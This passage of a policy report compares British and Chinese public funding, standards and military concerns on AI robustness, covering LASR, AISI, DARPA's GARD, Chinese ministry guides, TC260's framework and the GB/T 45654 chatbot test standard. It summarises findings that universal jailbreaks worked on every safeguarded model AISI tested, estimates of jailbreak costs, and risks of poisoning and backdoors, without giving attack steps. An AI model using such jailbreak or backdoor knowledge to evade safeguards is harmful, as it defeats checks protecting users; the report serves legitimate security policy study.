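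LASR's work in 2026 covers the security of agents, computing infrastructure and supply chains. LASR says it invited proposals on the first two in January and on supply chains in March. The supply-chain topic includes the hidden risks of building on models trained by others, the problem that TrojAI addressed.

Cisco, the network equipment company, became LASR's first technology partner. According to Plexal, it supported a ten-week programme that gave small companies money, advice and access to tools to develop protection for AI agents. Ten weeks is enough to build a prototype, but probably too short to find out whether it still works once attackers have studied it.

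Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) has drafted a metric as part of its wider work with the government. Its paper *AI Cybersecurity* describes the metric as a diagnostic tool for assessing how ready a country is to deal with AI security risks and where it should invest. The metric could help a minister set a budget, but it does not measure whether a particular model is hard to fool.

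LASR has published little under its own name. Its *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* describes the three research areas but lists no papers, and in May 2026 LASR's home page still had filler text in place of some research opportunities. The partner universities may have published LASR-funded work elsewhere. A doctorate usually takes at least three years, so it is too early to judge the students' research.

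### What AISI has found about safeguards

AISI publishes more figures, though it tests commercial chatbots and agents rather than military systems. By late 2025 it had studied more than 30 advanced models. It had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request, for every system whose safeguards it tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

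The effort needed to break a model rose 40-fold between two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, held six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness in the first test, but had to spend more than seven hours and invent a new attack in the second. UK AISI reports these results in working time rather than number of attempts.

Two models are not enough to establish a trend, and biological misuse is among the areas that companies defend best. AISI found that progress was much slower for other kinds of misuse and for open models, and that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models, and AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work companies put into their defences. A ministry therefore cannot assume that the most capable model is the most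 secure.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an outside test by the research group FAR.AI, found similar variation. It estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably, and the costs differed by a factor of more than 100. For the two strongest models, the testers found no universal jailbreak that cost less than about $14,000. That amount would deter most amateurs, but a hostile state could easily afford it.

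The UK AI Security Institute also worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on the poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues. The experiment is a good example of what open British public research can contribute, because its design is clear, its results are numerical, and other researchers can challenge its conclusions.

### How the spending compares

LASR's launch funding was worth a little over $10 million at the November 2024 exchange rate, almost the same amount as the Pentagon requested for a single year of GARD. Britain's economy is roughly an eighth the size of America's, so this is a respectable sum for the country, but it has to fund a much wider range of work than GARD did.

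| Work | Known funding | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | $10 million requested | 2024 financial year | Defending models against deception |
| LASR | £8.2 million | Not given at launch | Research and business support in AI security |
| Dstl's autonomous cyber defence programme | More than £20 million | Four years | Using AI to defend computer networks |
| AISI | £120 million extra | Announced October 2026 | Testing, research and technical standards |

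The figure for Dstl's spending on AI that protects networks comes from the *ARCD Newsletter* (2025) by Frazer-Nash, the company that ran the programme. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced almost 15 times as much money for AISI as LASR received at launch. On these figures, the government has put far more into testing commercial AI, and into AI that protects networks, than into LASR's research on attacks.

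The comparison is rough because LASR's founders expected industry to add money, neither Dstl's 2022 notice nor DASA's account of Advai gives a contract value, and the total cost of GARD is unknown. Even so, Britain does not appear to have funded anything like GARD, in which several teams worked for four years on shared tests.

### What Dstl could publish safely

Outsiders can read the research questions behind British defence projects but can find few of the results. Dstl could easily fix part of this by releasing the list of articles from its 2022 contract, which required the supplier's final report to record every article planned, submitted or published. The list would let other researchers find the papers and check the experiments, and it should not reveal secrets, since Dstl had required publication.

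Publishing the patches needs more care, because an enemy could copy a pattern or train its detectors to ignore it. Dstl could keep the patterns secret but publish how often they worked at several distances, compared with a plain cover, and whether they worked on detectors that the patterns' designers had never used. For LASR, a list of funded projects with the cost and results of each would be enough to start with.

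## China's state funding for robust AI research

China's government funds research on robust AI mainly through small parts of much larger AI programmes. It has no known public counterpart to GARD, in which several teams built defences and a separate team tested them. The closest match is a single task on AI security that the Ministry of Science and Technology set in 2020.

### The 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan is best known for its goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also calls for China to be able to assess and control AI security by 2025, and for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development, in the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

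These aims are vague. The State Council set a 2025 target of more than 400 billion yuan for the core AI industry, but gave no measure for its security goal. The risks it lists just before the word "reliable" are mostly social, such as changes in employment, violations of privacy and problems in international relations. The aims do not specify whether researchers should make a detector work in fog, protect it from a printed sheet designed to fool it, or do neither.

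### The 2020 task on AI security

The ministry carries out the plan partly through a national major programme on new-generation AI. It publishes guides that list research tasks, and groups of universities, institutes and companies compete for the funding. One of the 16 tasks in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *2018 Project Application Guide* was to develop new kinds of neural network. Its topics included learning from few examples, adversarial attacks and security. A consultation draft of the guide described the same task without mentioning attacks or security, so the ministry added them later. A separate task concerned distribution shift, in particular the sharp drop in some systems' performance when they move to a new setting.

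In the ministry's *2020 Project Application Guide*, AI security had a task of its own. The ministry wanted better adversarial training, models with provable robustness, and automatic ways to generate test cases for white-box and black-box settings. The winning team also had to meet numerical targets, including these:

- Formal verification had to work on at least three common kinds of deep learning model, with a million parameters or more.
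- Tests of defences had to handle networks with around 100 million parameters and respond in close to real time.
- The team had to produce at least three automated techniques for attack and defence, and a platform for simulating contests between attackers and defenders.

The task covers much of what DARPA funded through GARD and Assured Autonomy, but its targets are easier to meet on paper. They specify numbers of models, techniques and parameters, whereas GARD's targets specified how much lost accuracy a defence had to recover. The verification target also doesn't specify what the team has to prove, and proving that a network's answer stays the same is much easier when no pixel changes by more than 1 on the 255-point scale than when pixels may change by 8.

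The ministry planned to fund one or two projects for this task, each lasting three to five years and involving up to ten institutions. If the two best bids had similar scores but clearly different approaches, it could fund both and decide after the first stage how to continue. DARPA also funds competing approaches, but usually more of them, and for GARD it appointed a separate evaluator, a role the Chinese guide does not include.

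The ministry did not publish a budget for the task. An equal share of the 560 million yuan for all 22 tasks would be about 25 million yuan, or $3.5 million at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. Participants had to find at least twice as much from other sources. That would bring the total to more than $10 million, roughly what the Pentagon requested for one year of GARD.

### Robustness in the other guides

The wording of four guides gives a rough idea of how much attention the subject received:

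| Guide | Tasks | State funding (million yuan) | Tasks that use the word "robust" | Tasks that name attacks on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16 | 870 | 0 | 1 |
| 2020 | 22 | 560 | 5 | 1 |
| 2021 | 21 | 534 | 4 | 1 |
| 2022 | 16 | 472 | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the 75 tasks mention robustness and three mention attacks, but only the 2020 security task is mainly about either. The other robustness tasks that year included developing Chinese-language software and swarms of at least 100 unmanned vehicles that can cope with strong interference. Another was to improve neural networks' performance in noise by an order of magnitude. The ministry presumably meant that errors should fall to a tenth, since a model that is already right 60% of the time cannot become ten times as accurate.

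The ministry's *2021 Project Application Guide* (2021) places adversarial examples and poisoning under a task on privacy. Protecting privacy can make poisoning easier. For example, hospitals can train a shared model without showing each other their patients' records, but a dishonest participant can then poison the model more easily because nobody can inspect the data. The ministry wanted methods that would work across a million devices, but on security it asked only for "good" resistance to attack.

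Another 2021 task sought to improve robustness through causal reasoning. The ministry wanted models that discard misleading associations and depend less on the assumption that new data will resemble the training data. For example, a model that associates cows with grass may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. The task covers research on distribution shift, although its title mentions only causal reasoning and decision theory.

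By 2022 the ministry was running shared tests like those GARD relied on, but for a different purpose. The ministry's *2022 Project Application Guide* (2022) offered up to eight one-year projects on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products. Teams had to submit their work to public tests on a platform chosen by the ministry, which would use the results to decide whose funding to renew. Robustness was one of several qualities that the models were supposed to improve "significantly", but the guide set no numerical target for it. The ministry could therefore have organised a similar competition for defences.

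### Guides that only applicants can read

The 2022 guide is marked as visible only to registered users of the ministry's system, although a copy with a Peking University watermark is publicly available. The current guide is also restricted. Applicants for the first round of 2026 projects, which opened in June, had to log in or ask their university to see the topics, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026). The programme may now have a large robustness task that outsiders do not know about.

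Military research is even harder to check. The claim that China has no counterpart to GARD is therefore fairly well supported for the civilian guides of 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2022, but for 2026 it means only that nobody has announced one.

### The foundation's programme on explainable AI

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) runs a major research programme on "explainable and generalizable" AI, meaning AI whose reasons people can understand and which works beyond the examples it learned from. NSFC's *Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects* (2023) lists "poor robustness" first among the scientific problems the programme is meant to address, ahead of poor explainability and dependence on large amounts of data.

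Much less of this concern appears in the projects NSFC offered to fund. The figures below combine its planned number of grants with their approximate sizes:

| Guide | Research directions | Directions on model robustness or attacks | Planned grants | Total (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18 | 2 | 31–38 | 38–48 |
| 2025 | 17 | 0 | About 24 | 48–60 |
| 2026 | 11 | 0, judging by titles | About 9 | 22–30 |

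One of the two directions in 2023 was theory, including why different kinds of network are robust or stable. The other was privacy, including attacks, defences and repairs involving adversarial examples and backdoors. Both offered only the smaller type of grant, worth about 800,000 yuan ($111,000) over three years. AI Forge allows up to $1.5 million for a single year, although that has to cover overheads and the Chinese figure does not. The 2023 grants run until 31 December 2026, so some of their results may be still to come.

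NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) repeats the aim of tackling poor robustness but drops adversarial examples and backdoors. Some related work remains. One research direction includes detecting inputs unlike the training data, which would help a drone recognise that it is flying in fog. Another combines logic with deep learning to make AI more reliable, as DARPA's ANSR and CLARA programmes do. One project description uses the word "robustness", but it refers to the grids that engineers use in physical simulations.

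The 2026 topics lean further towards science and engineering. At least seven of the 11 listed in NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026) are applications, including fusion reactors, quantum physics, disease diagnosis and aircraft engines. NSFC also dropped the small grants, the only type that had covered adversarial examples. Rebecca Arcesati of the think tank MERICS links the call to China's ambition to lead a worldwide change in how scientists do research, according to the University of Marburg's summary of her analysis, *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026).

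The change is one of emphasis, since applying AI to science was already one of the programme's three core problems in 2023. NSFC still seeks research on guarantees through a separate programme on intelligent software, whose 2026 topics included the formal verification of systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. That programme planned about 12 grants of 2.8 million yuan each across 13 topics, so verification might receive one.

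### Tsinghua's "third-generation AI"

Tsinghua University in Beijing made robustness a more central aim. In May 2019, three months after DARPA announced GARD, Zhang Bo, the director of Tsinghua's AI institute, presented a plan for basic research on "third-generation AI". In Zhang's account, first-generation systems follow explicit rules given by researchers, while second-generation systems learn from data but are hard to explain and not robust. He said the third generation should be understandable and more robust.

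Xinhua's *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019) defines robustness as "an acceptably high performance even in worst-case scenarios". This definition is close to the objective of adversarial training and stricter than Li and colleagues' definition, which excludes attacks.

The news agency described the aim as leaving "no room" for adversarial examples, which was as absolute as GARD's aim that year. The announcement contained no budget, test or deadline. Zhu Jun, who headed the new research centre, said that progress on fundamental theories was hard to predict.

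### Papers and testing platforms

Research papers also help trace the funding, because authors usually list their grants. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) describes a form of adversarial training that uses a distribution of harmful changes to each image, rather than a single worst change. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) is about why networks fail. Both acknowledge grant 2017YFA0700904 from the National Key Research and Development Program, as well as several NSFC grants.

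*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) was funded by one national key grant, four NSFC grants, Shaanxi province and Zhejiang Lab. Companies also sponsored some of the research. The paper on adversarial training acknowledges Huawei and the American chipmaker Nvidia, and the paper on noise lists a research award from the bank JP Morgan. A search limited to national programmes with "robust" in their titles would miss all three papers.

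State universities have also built testing platforms. *Project Introduction*, from Beihang University's DIG laboratory, describes one for finding hidden defects in AI models and protecting against them, with demonstrations on images, speech and the emotional tone of text. The platform is part of a larger project to build an open-source AI community. It has a similar purpose to Armory, the GARD testbed, but *Project Introduction* doesn't include baseline scores, while Armory's developers published some that outsiders can examine.

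A research institute in Hangzhou, set up with Zhejiang University, has released AIcert, a platform that checks the quality of training data and the security of algorithms, models and the software they run on. In 2024 the city government funded the institute to develop tests for large models (Hangzhou institute news item on the award, 2024). The institute said China lacked automated ways to test the safety of these models. It planned to try the new tests in finance, where a bank could use them before buying a model.

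### Gaps that Chinese engineers see

Li and colleagues reviewed research on the resilience of AI, which they take to include robustness, resistance to attack, recovery and adaptation. They found no overall plan for such research in China. Most work went into training robust models and defending them in use, and much less into recovering from successful attacks or learning from them.

Li and colleagues also found that tests stay too close to laboratory conditions. Researchers typically measure accuracy or the success rate of an attack, one problem at a time, while a real system may face a broken sensor and an intruder at the same time. DARPA gave much the same reason for starting SABER. Li and colleagues were also worried about large language models, because many services may depend on one model and fail together.

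The extra computation required is another obstacle. The study estimates that adversarial training and similar methods increase the computation needed for training by 50% to 2,000%, and typically lower accuracy by 5% to 20%. With a 2,000% increase, a model that normally takes one day to train would take 21. Training on deliberately varied data adds only 5% to 200% and may slightly improve accuracy. These ranges come from work on different models and tasks, so they don't provide a fair comparison of the methods, but they help to explain why a company might skip adversarial training.

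Li and colleagues want the government to write a national strategy with a research roadmap and common standards. They also propose a shared testing platform with realistic scenarios from medicine, transport, finance and industry, including attackers who adapt to each defence. It would score defences on cost as well as success. The platform would be closer to GARD than anything in the public guides, and would improve on GARD's two main scores, which left out cost.

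### Low priority or spread across many programmes?

The guides partly support the view that robustness is a low priority. The ministry devoted one task in 75 to the security of models, and NSFC removed adversarial examples from a programme that still lists poor robustness as its first problem. When money was available for shared tests, the ministry spent it on making foundation models more capable. Li and colleagues, who have first-hand knowledge of the Chinese system, complain of a lack of leadership.

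But their own study also shows that the funding is scattered. It lists seven sources: a Chinese Academy of Engineering project, four NSFC grants, and a research grant and a laboratory project from Guangdong province. Counting mentions of "robust" in guides is also unreliable, because Chinese has two common terms for it, *lubang* and *wenjian*. The table of ministry guides counts only the first. A 2020 NSFC call on AI theory for complex systems uses the second, in a project mainly about explainability.

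Total spending on robustness would be a better guide than word counts, but nobody has published a reliable figure. Colvin, Liu and colleagues, of the American Science and Technology Policy Institute, identify four channels for China's civilian AI funding: NSFC, the national key research programmes, the "megaprojects" and government investment funds. They warn that uncertainty about the Chinese figures makes comparisons with American spending doubtful even for AI as a whole.

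China funds a fair amount of research on robustness, but the public record does not suggest that the government treats robustness as a separate goal and makes someone responsible for measuring progress. Doing so would matter more for finding out which defences work than for producing new ideas, which can come from any well-funded laboratory. Comparing defences requires teams to test them against the same attacks under the same rules, and separate grants rarely arrange this. Researchers could count robustness papers by grant number to show how much work the state supports, without waiting for the ministry to make its guides public.

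## China's AI safety standards and the military's concerns about reliability

The Chinese government also addresses robustness through standards for civilian AI, which regulators partly enforce when companies launch chatbots and similar services. It has no known public rules for military AI comparable to the Pentagon's test manual or the British directive JSP 936. Outsiders know of the military's concerns mainly from articles by officers and engineers and from procurement notices.

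### The AI Safety Governance Framework

In September 2024, TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, released the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, which lists the risks of AI and suggests what developers, service providers and users should do about them. The risks include poor robustness, adversarial attacks, poisoned data, tampering with a model (such as planting a backdoor), and flaws in a foundation model that pass to the products companies build on it.

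The technical measures are much less extensive than the list of risks. The only two for models and algorithms are to make AI easier to explain and to adopt secure development standards that remove flaws and "enhance robustness". TC260 does not single out a defence such as adversarial training or set a target.

TC260's guidelines for developers, providers and users are more practical. Suppose a power company uses a model to find cracked insulators in drone photographs. The developer should evaluate how much outside interference the model tolerates, tell the company, and be able to restore an earlier version. The service provider should make sure the system keeps "a minimum level of effective functionality" during faults and attacks. The power company should be able to switch quickly to human inspectors after an accident. This is good advice, but the guidelines, much like the British rules,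 don't specify how much interference a model should tolerate or what the minimum level is.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is voluntary. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a "toolbox" that prepared the ground for more detailed rules.

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released a second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It still lists robustness, adversarial attacks and poisoning among its risks, according to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The main addition is a scale of five risk levels, from low to "extremely serious". *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains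 that the level depends on the system's use, its intelligence and the scale of its application. The insulator model might rank low if it advised one inspector, but much higher if it decided which power lines to shut down across a province.

The second version also gives more attention to open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call its response to the risks of these models "unsatisfying", because it only proposes better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. It acknowledges that a downloaded model may contain a backdoor but does not explain how a company could test for one.

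Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, expect China to turn this guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States. TC260 has moved quickly. Within four months of the guidance's first version, it had drafted a list of the standards it would need. Ten days after the second version, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

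Moving quickly does not guarantee that robustness will come first, however. One of the first standards to follow concerned labels on AI-generated content, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* records that the standard became mandatory in September 2025. This fits Sheehan and Singer's view that control of politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding rules on AI.

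### What a tester has to do

China has had a national standard for assessing machine learning algorithms since March 2024. The Standardization Administration of China's *Information security technology* (2023), numbered GB/T 42888, sets security requirements for algorithms from design to retirement, and methods for checking whether they are met. The standard is recommended, not mandatory. More than half of its pages are annexes on recommendation services, such as software that chooses content for each user.

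A newer standard for generative AI, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has much more detailed tests. It is numbered GB/T 45654 and took effect in November 2025. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, along with universities and government bodies.

The tester first builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and updates it at least once a month. Each of the 17 risks involving political, criminal or discriminatory content needs at least 50 questions. The others, such as breaches of privacy and copyright, need at least 20 each. The tester also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should answer, including some on Chinese history and culture, so a model that refuses everything fails.

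These are the main checks that follow:

| Check | What the tester examines | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | At least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
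| Answers, by software | At least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Backdoors | Technical plans and training records | Methods and records exist for finding and handling them |
| Malicious inputs | Monitoring documents and logs | Detection methods and logs exist |

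British project teams have no such pass marks. The sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to make the Chinese pass marks meaningful, because a model that gave acceptable answers 88% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of reaching 90% on one sample.

But the pass marks measure how acceptable the content is, not how well the model withstands an attack. A model that barely passes may give a bad answer to one risky question in ten. If the answers are independent, a user who asks seven such questions has about an even chance of getting at least one bad answer, without any special technique. Someone who studies the model and rewords the questions would probably get bad answers more often.

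The standard also directs companies to improve their models with a bank of risky questions and then test them again. It does not explicitly require the final test to use different questions, so a company could train its model on the same questions used to test it. Regulators could prevent this by keeping their own hidden bank of questions, as NIST kept a hidden bank of models in TrojAI.

The last two checks in the table are closest to the American research on robustness, but they are the weakest. The tester does not plant a backdoor to see whether the company finds it, or attack the model to see whether the company's monitoring detects the attack. A company could pass the backdoor check with careful records of a method that does not work, which is a real possibility given TrojAI's poor results on its later language models.

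The standard's purpose is easy to misjudge in translation because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The drafters used "security" in their English title, but the translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mostly chose "safety". They judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than sabotage, and the standard's tests support that choice.

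### How registration makes the tests hard to avoid

Although GB/T 45654 is only a recommended standard, companies that offer chatbots to the public have a strong reason to follow it. Under 2023 rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and other ministries, services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and complete a filing with the regulator.

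TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (February 2024) gave the regulator the criteria it needed for the assessment. It required providers to assess their services and submit the results when they filed. SESEC describes the document as support for the 2023 rules. The national standard developed from it has the same role, so a company that ignores that standard risks delaying or losing its right to launch.

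By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local regulators had also registered 435 applications and functions, a separate category for products that call an already filed model. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists another 48 services and 46 applications for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert reports a further 72 services and 49 applications for March and April. If the regulator removed none, the totals reached 868 services and 530 applications by the end of April.

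These totals show that the procedure reaches a large part of the industry, but not how many services failed or only just passed. The CSET translators also question how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard when Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models often.

Many AI systems are exempt from these tests. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that generative products need two filings, one for the algorithm and one for the generative service, while older kinds of AI need only the algorithm filing. A vision model that generates nothing therefore doesn't have to pass the chatbot tests, even if a misreading could cause an accident. The standard covers only services to the public, so it does not apply to a detector on a military drone.

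In its 2024 framework, TC260 had instead proposed registering systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning power, as well as those used in particular industries, and requiring protection throughout their life. These criteria would suit robustness better, because a model that controls a power grid can do great damage even if it doesn't influence people's opinions.

Most of the changes in 2026 have concerned other risks. In April the regulator issued rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users, and the rules took effect on 15 July. Progress on defending against attacks has been slower. In January the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a state research institute, wrote that defences for AI were still at an exploratory stage and that testing its safety was becoming harder.

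### What Chinese defence authors worry about

*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviews 59 Chinese-language journal articles published between 2020 and 2022 by officers and researchers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), defence engineers, and academics. It reports that these writers saw AI as a unique opportunity to catch up with or overtake the American armed forces, but that many of them thought the PLA was still behind in developing and fielding it.

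CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict* reports that many also feared AI could cause a conflict to escalate rapidly and uncontrollably, possibly to nuclear war. Fragile models would add to this danger. If a warning system mistook a decoy for a missile launcher and other software responded within seconds, officers would have little time to notice the mistake.

Articles in PLA media also complain that the "availability and interpretability of the data are poor", according to an analyst named Baughman cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*. Baughman thinks the United States and China both have trouble building good military datasets, but that the PLA may have more trouble because it lacks recent combat experience.

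That inference is plausible, since China last fought a major war in 1979. The PLA can collect data from exercises instead, but a model trained on that data may learn patterns specific to the exercises. If the troops playing the enemy always hide their lorries under the same few kinds of netting, a detector may learn to find the netting rather than the lorries. It could then score well in every exercise but miss a lorry hidden under a different kind of netting.

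*AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the American research institute NBR, identifies unreliability as a major obstacle to software that helps commanders make decisions, along with shortages of trustworthy data and skilled people. NBR also suggests that corruption among senior officers could make China's leaders want such software anyway, as protection against disloyalty. If so, the PLA might adopt it before it is reliable. This is a foreign interpretation of the leaders' motives, and no public order confirms it.

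In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick also questions whether the PLA has enough skilled people and whether its centralised decision-making suits decision-support software. A skills shortage would affect testing as well as development, as it has in Britain.

Evidence about deliberate deception is harder to find, but researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology have studied how to measure resistance to it. *A Review of Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Image Classification* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2022) surveys ways of testing image classifiers against adversarial examples. The review appeared in an open computing journal and lists grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, so some civilian research money supports this work at a military university. It is good evidence that military researchers understand the problem, but it does not show that the PLA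 tests its own detectors this way.

An officer writing one of these articles may also stress a weakness to win money for fixing it, or leave out one that the censors consider sensitive. CSET's sample ends in 2022, before the recent spread of large language models. It also mixes serving officers with civilian academics, so a worry that many of them share is not necessarily the PLA's official position.

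### Tenders, contests and defence companies

Purchasing documents are closer to official decisions because they show what military units want to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, covering areas such as command, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting. Another CSET study uses 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in the same two years.

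Procurement requests and awards show what a unit hopes to get and which supplier it chose, but not whether the product works in fog or under attack. The samples also leave out anything the PLA buys in secret, which could well include test attacks on its own AI. No Chinese counterpart to DARPA's SABER is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since SABER itself is largely secret.

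The defence industry shows clearer signs of expertise. The 30th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence electronics company, led the drafting of a standard for assessing the security of AI algorithms. According to the drafting notes published by the Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association (2025), the draft had a chapter on testing with adversarial attacks, followed by separate requirements for generative models and for discriminative models, such as object detectors. The draft therefore covered discriminative models, which the national chatbot standard leaves out.

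The finished standard, T/CSAS 0030-2025, covers algorithms from design to updates. A provincial association issued it, so it has less authority than a national standard. Another of the company's institutes, the 15th, helped to draft the national standard on machine learning algorithms. The company evidently employs people who know how to test AI, and some of them very probably work on military systems, but the documents concern civilian standards and mention no weapons.

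Universities are training more people in these skills. Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2026) published the guide to a national student contest in attacking and defending AI systems. The organisers planned challenges on backdoors, poisoned data and stolen models, set in industries such as finance, electricity, medicine and low-altitude aviation. The civilian contest may produce recruits for defence companies, but nothing in the guide suggests that the PLA is involved.

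NBR suggests that foreign researchers could use successful civilian decision-making software as a sign of the PLA's likely progress. Civilian success may indicate the PLA's general capability, since civilian and military software can share models. But it is a poor guide to robustness, because a civilian planning tool can succeed for years without anyone jamming its sensors or feeding it false reports.
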